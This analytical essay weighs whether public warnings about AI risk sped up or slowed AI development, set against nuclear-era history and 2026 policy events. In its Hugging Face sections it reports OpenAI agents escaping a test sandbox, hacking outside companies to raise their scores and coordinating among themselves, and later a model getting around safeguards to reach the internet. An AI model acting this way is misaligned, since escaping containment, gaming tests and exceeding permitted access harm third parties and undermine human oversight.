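Critics thought they had a clear example in February 2026, when Anthropic fell out with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The military was using Claude in classified operations, but Anthropic would not let it use the model for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that fire without a human decision. Hegseth demanded unrestricted use. A conversation published by the Hoover Institution (2026) frames the central question as whether a private company can insist on such limits when national security is at stake. On 27 February (Dispatches, *AI and Its Discontents*), Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI instead.

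A few days later, the technology writer Casey Mock blamed the people warning about AI, in an essay that New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) quotes. He compared Hegseth to a six-year-old who has watched McDonald's advertisements all day and then passes a McDonald's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, took up the argument in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He wrote that the warnings had given AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

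Their argument begins with the claim that people worried about AI spent years telling Washington that it was the most consequential technology in history and that whoever controlled it would control the future. That is certainly true, but AI companies, investors and Schmidt's commission said the same, so an official who had never heard of Yudkowsky could have picked up the idea from them.

The argument also requires officials to have believed the warnings. Some of Biden's did, while Trump's disagreed among themselves, as Krishnan's remark shows. Mock thinks that once policymakers accepted that AI was exceptional, they gave up the case for governing it like any other technology. That is plausible for the Biden administration, but harder to see in Sacks's plan to export as much American technology as possible, which treats AI more like a telephone network than a catastrophic threat.

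Mock and Marcus also need to show that this belief explains what Hegseth wanted, and they have little evidence that it does. Marcus says only that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype", and neither quotes an official giving that reason. The Pentagon had other reasons to want AI. It had been urging technology companies to work with it since 2019, and its annual request for AI money rose from about $800 million to $1.8 billion between 2021 and 2024. In January 2026 Hegseth had ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, a rule that covered every supplier. Military staff had also used Claude and could judge its quality for themselves.

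Marcus says governments wanted the technology so badly that they took it "by force". Yet the government punished Anthropic by steering its own business away from the company, which would be odd if officials thought the technology would decide the future. The punishment makes more sense as part of a dispute over who sets the rules. Mock could fairly reply that an impulsive man may damage something he wants but isn't allowed to have. Part of Mock's complaint is that the warners expected officials to behave rationally.

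Finally, both critics say that the predictions of imminent AGI were wrong, so officials were chasing something that didn't exist. That claim has become harder to defend since March 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in September, according to Axios, the company said that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Neither event shows that AGI has arrived. But the more AI can do, the less warnings are needed to explain why an army wants it. The critics' argument is strongest if the technology is weak and officials learned about its supposed power mainly from people who feared it.

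### September 2026

In September 2026 researchers at the leading laboratories warned more bluntly than before. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one understands the stakes, and Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Salon reported that Trump called the idea of an AI apocalypse a "hoax". He also said any attempt to rein in AI would help China.

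Bessent's remark comes close to what critics of the warnings fear, because he described AI as decisive and concluded that America must go faster. Trump's remark fits that fear poorly, because he said he didn't believe the warning, and he had a reason to race anyway. Both men were defending a policy that was already more than a year old, so it can't have originated with the September warnings.

Yet the same administration agreed to talk to China about the danger. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Axios covered the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

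September's warnings don't deserve all the credit for this. Transformer had already mentioned a Wall Street Journal report, from before the autumn's alarm, that the two countries were considering official talks on AI. The incident at Hugging Face may have made a channel for reporting accidents look more useful, but neither government has said so. The warnings may still have made it easier for Trump to agree to something his supporters might otherwise have called weakness.

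The Wall Street Journal had reported that Bessent would lead the talks. He could refuse to pause alone and still negotiate without contradicting himself, since a government that won't stop while its rival continues might stop if it could check that the rival had stopped too. Race framing makes such talks harder. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", had undercut people in China who were arguing for safety measures. Washington calls the new talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

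## What did warnings do in the nuclear arms race?

Americans who want a state AGI programme often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. That project also followed a warning from scientists who feared the weapon they described. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist behind the warning, has a reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology years ahead and reducing the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a study in which Katja Grace set out to learn whether that story was true and what it could teach people worried about AI.

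### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He patented the idea to control it, and by 1936 the British government had agreed to keep the patent secret, according to AI Impacts. He also proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

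In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, a bomb might be possible, and he wanted physicists outside Germany to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi explained there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, perhaps 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

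Szilard and a colleague saw the neutrons on 3 March. Two weeks later a French team under Frédéric Joliot published the same finding in *Nature*. Szilard and his friends asked the French to hold back further results, and several prominent physicists, including Niels Bohr, agreed to join the pact. Joliot refused. Weart found that the French thought a bomb was many years away and could hardly believe every laboratory would keep such an agreement. They might also lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power if somebody else published first. Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard's first letter without mentioning secrecy, so the proposal looked like the private scheme of a few refugees.

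Columbia then published too. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account, that publication continued freely for about another year, until American physicists began to organise their own censorship in 1940. The censorship kept one important result out of the journals, that graphite could be used to control a chain reaction. German physicists had wrongly rejected graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce, so withholding the result may have done some good. But Soviet physicists noticed that famous physicists had stopped appearing in the journals and guessed why. Bostrom described this danger when he wrote that clumsy suppression draws attention to an idea's value.

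Nobody could have hidden the basic idea of an atomic bomb. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, found it was "common knowledge" in 1939 that an awesomely destructive bomb had come closer, so Szilard could hope to keep only the technical details secret.

### From the letter to the bomb

In July 1939 Szilard began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Albert Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner drove to Long Island to ask him to warn Belgium. The economist Alexander Sachs then told Szilard that the matter belonged in the White House and offered to deliver a letter himself. Within a few weeks, a plan to keep uranium from Germany had become a request for American research.

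Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, was private, unlike the AI warnings discussed so far. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes the letter's warning that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. Einstein believed that the German government was supporting uranium research, and he urged Roosevelt to do the same.

Sachs saw Roosevelt on 11 October, after war had broken out in Europe. "This requires action," Roosevelt told an aide, according to the Nuclear Museum. Roosevelt then appointed a committee. Gosling (2010) records in *The Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, that the government's first spending was $6,000, in February 1940.

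Szilard described what followed in a 1960 draft, *America 1938 through November 1940*. Between June 1939 and April 1940, he wrote, nobody in the United States was running an experiment on whether a chain reaction was possible. He got another meeting only by threatening to publish his plans for a graphite reactor. Later the committee's chairman dissolved its group of scientific advisers because Congress might object if the money was wasted on foreigners' advice. By Szilard's account, that stopped the work for six months. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that a bomb could not be ready before 1945.

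A British report helped change American officials' minds about building an atomic bomb. The MAUD Committee, which Britain had set up in spring 1940, calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form that fissions most readily, would make an enormous explosion. It concluded that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, which might be ready in two years. The Department of Energy's account, *The MAUD Report*, credits these specific plans and the standing of the scientists behind them with helping the American effort "turn the corner". James Conant, one of the officials in charge of American war research, had been sceptical until he saw a definite design. The Nuclear Museum quotes him as saying in September 1941, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first."

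Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief organiser of wartime science, took the British findings to him on 9 October 1941. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* says Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but not to start production. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor two months later. Roosevelt approved Bush's next report in January 1942, and by spring the project had plenty of money but too little time. He gave the full programme final approval on 28 December 1942.

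### How much did the letter matter?

In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) says he thinks Einstein's letter mattered much less than people suppose. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others and might have set up a committee without the letter. By early 1941, the committee he did set up had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely soon. If nothing further had happened, Wellerstein thinks, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. He suggests that the letter became famous partly because the government slipped copies of it into the Smyth Report; a celebrated pacifist's support made the bomb easier to defend.

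The sequence of events supports him. Nearly two years passed between Roosevelt's first meeting with Sachs and his meeting with Bush, and according to Szilard, the committee that the letter led to sometimes delayed the work.

But the MAUD Committee also owed its existence to a warning. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, wrote a secret memorandum that explained how a bomb could work and said Germany might already be building one. They would still have been afraid if Einstein had stayed silent. His letter was one additional warning, and very little might have changed without it, though a great deal probably would have if no physicist had feared a German bomb.

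The effect of that fear is harder to separate from the effect of the war itself. Roosevelt authorised serious research before Pearl Harbor, so that step didn't require the country to be at war. The decisions to build factories all came afterwards, when a government would pay for almost any weapon that might be ready in time.

### The German decision

Germany did have a uranium project when Einstein signed his letter, or soon afterwards. The mistake was to assume that it would become a crash programme. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against one. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, gives three reasons:

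- The physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war.
- Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons.
- Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

The Allies didn't know this. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States had little reliable intelligence on the German effort until late in the war, when a mission called ALSOS followed the armies into Europe and found that the work had never got beyond the laboratory stage. In a February 1944 memorandum, *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard still presumed that America had lost its early lead, though Germany had by then been out of the race for about twenty months.

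Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, learned late in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and resigned. Belfield says he was the only scientist who resigned. The others had also joined to beat Germany, but by then they had colleagues, momentum and a nearly finished weapon, and they stayed.

Belfield argues that the scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because the United States would have struggled to justify spending 0.4 per cent of its GDP in a single year on a speculative bomb in peacetime. The decade is a guess, and it assumes the Soviet Union would also have taken its time. He accepts that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew in 1939, but a commenter on his post still accused him of hindsight, since Hitler could have ended up the only one with the bomb. Einstein's letter was a reasonable warning when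 he signed it. The later failure was that nobody checked it properly for years, and nearly everybody kept working after learning that Germany had no bomb.

Einstein came to regret his part. CounterPunch's *Einstein's Atomic Regrets* (2019) quotes him saying that he "never would have moved a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail. It attributes the line to his 1950 book, though biographers usually trace it to a slightly different version in a 1947 *Newsweek* article. In 1954 he told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter had been the one great mistake of his life. According to Pauling's note, he added that there had been some justification, because the Germans might have made the bomb.

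Szilard's view is less clear. After the first controlled chain reaction, in December 1942, he told Fermi that it would be remembered as a black day in human history. In July 1945 he organised a petition, with 70 signatures, asking that the United States not use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender. Yet in his 1960 draft he still sounded exasperated that the government had moved so slowly in 1940.

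### The missile gap

Belfield's other case is Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. As a schoolboy in 1944, Ellsberg wrote an essay against nuclear weapons. In 1958 he spent a summer at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Secret estimates and his colleagues' analyses convinced him that the Soviet Union was about to gain an overwhelming lead in intercontinental missiles. He returned the next year as a permanent employee. The Gaither Report, a secret study for the White House, had warned of this "missile gap" in November 1957, a month after Sputnik. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961. That many missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

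According to Ellsberg's memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, a new intelligence estimate in 1961 lowered the count of Soviet missiles to four, when the United States had about forty. Khrushchev had boasted that his factories were turning missiles out "like sausages", but he was bluffing, and he had passed up the only period in which a crash programme might have given him a decisive lead. The American build-up continued after the new estimate. Belfield partly blames secrecy, since the Army and Navy had doubted that the Soviets were ahead and the new estimate was classified above "Top Secret".

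He thinks the alarm brought the missiles forward by about five years, which seems too strong. By his own chronology, the United States had already tried and failed to launch one in June 1957, five months before the Gaither Report, so alarm about the gap can explain the programme's size and haste but not its existence. Sputnik had also given Americans a real reason to worry about Soviet rockets.

In both cases, the rival turned out not to be racing. Another commenter pointed out that Belfield only briefly mentions cases where a country underestimated its rival, such as the American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, which took them four years. Belfield replied that he meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to show that countries typically overestimate their rivals.

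### Fallout and the test ban

Scientists' warnings also helped restrain the arms race. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Over the next few years scientists warned that fallout from such tests was spreading around the world. It contained strontium-90, which the body absorbs into bone much as it does calcium. In 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists. In St Louis, researchers asked parents for their children's baby teeth and found that the strontium-90 in them had risen with the testing.

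In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. When President Kennedy presented it on television, he spoke of children with cancer in their bones. He was using the scientists' argument to defend his policy, which is better evidence of their influence than the order of events alone.

Other factors besides the warnings helped bring about the test ban treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders. Each side could detect most atmospheric tests from a distance, so neither had to trust the other much. Both could also keep testing underground, and they did. The treaty removed most of the fallout but left the arms race largely intact.

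### What decided the result

| Warning | Rival named | Advantage on offer | Audience | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's secrecy appeal, 1939 | Germany | None | Physicists | Restraint | France refused; censorship came a year later |
| Einstein letter, 1939 | Germany | Vague | Government at peace | Research | A committee and $6,000 |
| MAUD report, 1941 | Germany | A definite weapon | Governments at war or close to it | A programme | The Manhattan Project |
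| Szilard's petition, 1945 | None | None | Government at war | Restraint | It never reached the president |
| Gaither Report, 1957 | Soviet Union | Safety from attack | Government in a cold war | A programme | A faster missile build-up |
| Fallout warnings, 1954–63 | None | None | The public and governments | Restraint | A partial test ban |

Six cases are too few to separate this many causes, but some comparisons help. The Einstein letter and the MAUD report both reached Roosevelt, and fear of Germany lay behind both. The letter said a bomb was conceivable, though perhaps too heavy for an aeroplane, while the MAUD report gave a bomb's weight, a method for making it and a date by which it could be ready. Naming a rival got Roosevelt's attention, but he committed substantial money only after the British had described a usable weapon and the United States had entered the war.

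Szilard's two appeals for restraint failed for different reasons. In 1939 he needed every laboratory to agree not to publish, and any one of them could gain by publishing. In 1945 he was asking a government not to use a weapon it had already paid for, and James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept his petition from President Truman. Restraint was easier to win on fallout because it was already in children's teeth, the generals lost little by stopping it, and each government could check whether the other had stopped.

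A request for restraint isn't always harmless either. A third commenter on Belfield's post says that Japan supposedly began its biological weapons programme because Westerners were writing about the dangers of germ warfare and the need to ban it, and the Japanese assumed that Western countries had programmes of their own. If true, this is an almost pure attention hazard. The claim needs better support than a comment, but it is a reason not to assume that the wording of a request determines whether it speeds up a race.

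### Where AI is similar

People who warn about AI come closest to repeating the Einstein letter when they name China and ask for a programme. Belfield feared in 2022 that people worried about AI would one day do this, after persuading themselves that a dangerous opponent had some chance of reaching AGI first. He also saw a resemblance in temperament. Ellsberg and a colleague at RAND, both in their late twenties, didn't join its generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect, and Belfield had heard people in AI safety say the same about their own pensions.

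Open letters asking every laboratory to pause look more like Szilard's appeal to Joliot and run into the same objections. Each laboratory doubts that the others will comply, and each fears for its funding if it alone stops.

The largest difference between the nuclear and AI races is money. Nobody could sell an atomic bomb to the public, so only a government could pay for one, and in 1939 the government had to be persuaded that the bomb was worth having. Belfield estimated that an AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $84 billion a year. Anthropic alone raised more than that when it sold shares. A warning does less to attract funding when customers and investors can already see a usable advantage.

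The danger also differs. The physicists feared that the wrong people would get a working bomb, which was a reason to build one first. Many warnings about AI concern a machine that nobody, including its builders, can control. The nearest nuclear equivalent is Heisenberg's doubt about whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That doubt may have influenced the German leadership, though the practical objections to building a bomb were probably enough to dissuade them. American physicists had the same worry and went ahead after calculating that it wouldn't happen, but nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

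People who warned about nuclear fallout could cite strontium found in teeth. Most warnings about AI concern something that hasn't happened yet, although the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave the people making them one real incident to cite. Verifying an agreement on AI would also be harder, because a nuclear test in the atmosphere leaves traces that other countries can detect, while a company or government can train a model inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Belfield suggested watching for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, which is how Soviet physicists found out about the Manhattan Project.

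## Have warnings slowed AI development or made it safer?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories to pause training for six months, a request much like Szilard's to his fellow physicists. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If they couldn't arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules that independent auditors could check. The letter, which has 31,810 signatures, also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large collections of chips, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

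No laboratory paused. At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Cory Booker said, "There will be no pause," and pointed out that nobody had the power to enforce one, according to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT*. PBS's *Watch live* lists Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, among the witnesses, and the letter may have helped him get to testify. But Altman was the main witness, and ChatGPT is enough to explain why senators wanted to question him.

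### Hassabis's objection

Demis Hassabis refused to sign the call for a pause and thought a pause could have made things worse. He told his biographer, Mallaby, that only the signatories would have stopped, whereas a useful pause would need the whole world, including China, and somebody to monitor it. He imagined a ten-year moratorium during which chips and data centres kept improving. When it ended, a programming prodigy in his parents' garage would have a home computer as powerful as a data centre, and the race would be "insane". In 2023, by contrast, there were only a few leading competitors, and they all knew each other.

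This argument is much stronger against a ten-year pause than against the six-month pause proposed in the letter. If the price of computing halves every two years, as in the earlier hypothetical example, the same budget buys 32 times as much computing after ten years but only about 19 per cent more after six months. Hassabis also assumed that chips would improve as fast during a pause as without one. AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so a long pause in training would probably slow that improvement.

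His doubt about who would comply is harder to answer. Altman and Amodei didn't sign either, and a pause by all the key developers needed all three. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought only a government ban on building the most advanced systems would be enough.

### What officials did with the warnings

The extinction statement of May 2023 asked for much less. It was a single sentence that committed no company to doing anything, which made it easier for Hassabis and Altman to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named both among the signatories, alongside the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the organisers wanted to "open up discussion". Hassabis told Mallaby that he had thought long and hard about the statement and would have liked another sentence about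 AI's benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to contradict the idea that there was no risk, so that a conversation with governments could begin.

The statement succeeded by that modest standard. Ursula von der Leyen referred to it in September 2023 when she proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel, according to ANSA (2023). The next month, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said that when so many of the biggest developers warn of these risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He announced that Britain would set up the world's first AI Safety Institute, and a week later he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

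Politicians rarely come closer than this to saying that a warning caused a policy. But Sunak also cited an assessment by the intelligence services and dangers other than AI escaping human control, such as terrorists using AI to build weapons. In April, after the pause letter but a month before the extinction statement, his government had already announced the £100 million taskforce that became the institute.

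He also told people not to lose sleep over extinction and said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". In the same speech he promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £100 million to accelerate the use of AI in medicine. He justified this spending by its benefits for growth and health, so it is poor evidence that the warning sped up AI. But the speech shows that a government can accept a warning, fund safety research and keep promoting the technology.

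When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in 2026, the institute could test the model's hacking ability, so the public didn't have to rely on the company's word. Testing can give a government grounds to intervene, but it doesn't slow development by itself.

The pause letter drew a response from lawmakers working on the European Union's AI Act. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023), including the two in charge of the Act, wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They accepted its core message that powerful AI needed political attention, promised to add rules for foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT), and called for a global summit. The final Act, adopted in 2024, contains rules for these models.

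The letter deserves only part of the credit. The Act had been in draft for nearly two years, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*, and EU governments had already proposed some rules for general-purpose AI in 2022. The twelve members also said that the arrival of powerful AI, and the public's access to it, had made them reconsider their work. The letter may have made them act sooner or more firmly on a problem they had already noticed because of ChatGPT.

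### Do people stop worrying about present harms?

*Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, notes that by the time of the Bletchley summit, politicians had discussed whether AI could cause human extinction in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Critics complained that these discussions drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about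 its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that tone would not differ between the groups.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Both effects were modest but remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points and not significant after correction.

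The same headlines didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms. In the first experiment, people rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing such harms. The second experiment provided the best evidence for distraction, as ratings of how much present harms would matter fell by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of significance after correction. But the larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance. Its participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

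These results make it unlikely that warnings crowd out ordinary readers' other worries. They are weaker evidence about politicians, because a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can find time for two difficult laws. The experiments therefore don't refute Kayser-Bril's complaint that European leaders turned away from rules on present harms. They also didn't test whether readers became keener to build AI or invest in it. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how powerful they thought AI was and whether they supported policies to govern it, but their article doesn't report those results.

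MIRI claims more influence on legislators. In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reported that after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list and interviews with them received millions of views. MIRI also reported that "various" members of Congress had said it had a valuable impact on their thinking, and that conversations with policymakers had become more productive.

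This account comes from MIRI's own appeal for $6 million. It doesn't name the members of Congress, and politicians are often polite to authors. MIRI did acknowledge that it was too early to assess the book's effect confidently and that "it remains to be seen how much this translates into action".

### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2026, for the first time, warnings coincided with serious incidents and leading companies stopped some of their work. The dates help show which caused what.

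The companies began asking for restraint before the worst incident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Anthropic had warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In mid-July, Hassabis proposed an industry body to test the most advanced models. Both proposals followed the announcement of Mythos in April, so the companies may have been reacting to what their own models could do. But neither can have been a response to the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody outside the companies involved yet knew about.

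The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, were taking a cybersecurity test in a locked environment. They escaped onto the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, to try to improve their scores. METR, the organisation that had measured Mythos, later found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

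Altman said a model's escape from its test environment was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also attributed the pause to the escape, and reported that OpenAI was moving resources to safety. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. There is good evidence that the escape caused the pause, because OpenAI acted soon afterwards and gave an embarrassing reason. Altman had been giving and hearing warnings about AI since at least 2015 without stopping work on it.

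More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Unlike the outsiders who had asked the companies to stop in 2023, these employees were asking the government to make stopping possible. They said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from stopping alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

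The petition shows why it is hard to separate the effects of incidents from those of warnings. The summer's events probably persuaded many people to sign, but the idea they supported was much older. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear reaction, an argument Yudkowsky had been making for years.

Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the most advanced work seemed almost paused by 19 August, and compared it to a motor race in which every driver slows down behind a safety car. A rule requires the drivers to slow down, but he noted that AI companies had no formal agreement.

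### September's warnings and the second incident

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists former researchers' warnings, resignations and security disclosures together as the background. The summary in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) mentions the incidents and concerns about more capable systems, but not the resignations.

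Coxon probably didn't change Altman's mind, because Altman had already told reporters that summer that AI development needed pacing and that he had discussed this with the White House. The resignation may have made it more urgent for him to tell his own employees the same thing, as some of them must have wondered whether to resign too.

Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement. He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also supported independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping. Coxon's thread may have led Amodei to publish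 sooner, but it can't have given him the idea, since Anthropic had already asked in June for a way to pause.

In another incident on 20 September, one of OpenAI's models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training of its most powerful models without waiting for other companies to slow down. Earlier that month, amid the warnings, Altman had said that OpenAI might slow down if they did.

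On 29 September, four days after the US-China dialogue was announced, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company, but it was voluntary and had no legal force. Earlier that month, Trump had dismissed the idea of an AI apocalypse, so the warnings evidently hadn't convinced him. They may still have helped create political pressure that he wanted to relieve, as the incidents surely did.

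### State laws came first

The clearest cases of warnings leading to legal requirements are two American state laws, both signed before the 2026 incidents. In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law requiring the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

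The California law grew out of the stricter bill that Andreessen Horowitz's website attacked, which the Center for AI Safety's political arm had co-sponsored. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 but asked a group of experts for advice, and legislators drew on their report for the 2025 law. An organisation known for warning about extinction had therefore helped to write the bill that led to the law, before any AI agents had broken into a company.

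Neither law limits what a company may train or how quickly. They may make development safer, because a company that must publish its precautions can more easily be caught ignoring them. That depends on how strictly the states enforce the laws, and New York's law has no enforcement record to judge yet.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". He said Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to make it behave as intended.

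If Amodei's account is accurate, this is the strongest evidence that concern about AI can slow a leading company without its being forced to by an accident of its own. But the rest of the industry had just been through several alarming months, and Anthropic may have been trying to avoid an incident like OpenAI's. Its own models had also broken into outside organisations during tests earlier in the year. The delay could also bring good publicity, but it was an expensive way to get it.

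Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival and about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China.

AI as a whole would probably slow down by less than the company that delays. Suppose Anthropic is four weeks ahead of its nearest rival. If it delays by six weeks, the rival reaches the next level first, only four weeks later than Anthropic would have, and Anthropic falls two weeks behind. If close rivals cut more corners, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, the delay could also make the race more dangerous. This is why the petition's signatories wanted everyone to slow down together.

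UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also continued smaller-scale research, which would recover some of the lost time. But the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones.

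The same day, OpenAI published its own proposals in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The autumn's pauses had not stopped OpenAI from releasing products. In late November, thezvi noted in the newsletter *AI #196* that the company had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2.

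Amodei's essay also proposed principles for a federal law, including mandatory testing and a regulator that could block the release of a dangerous model. Lotz reported growing calls for new restrictions before power shifts in Washington. Congress had not passed such a law when he wrote, so the companies could still abandon most of what they had promised.

### Did earlier warnings prepare people for the incidents?

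OpenAI might have paused after the attack on Hugging Face even if nobody had warned of extinction, because a company whose software breaks into other businesses has legal and commercial reasons to switch it off. The petition and the calls for a coordinated slowdown are harder to explain by those reasons, because employees don't usually respond to an ordinary security failure by asking the government to slow down their whole industry.

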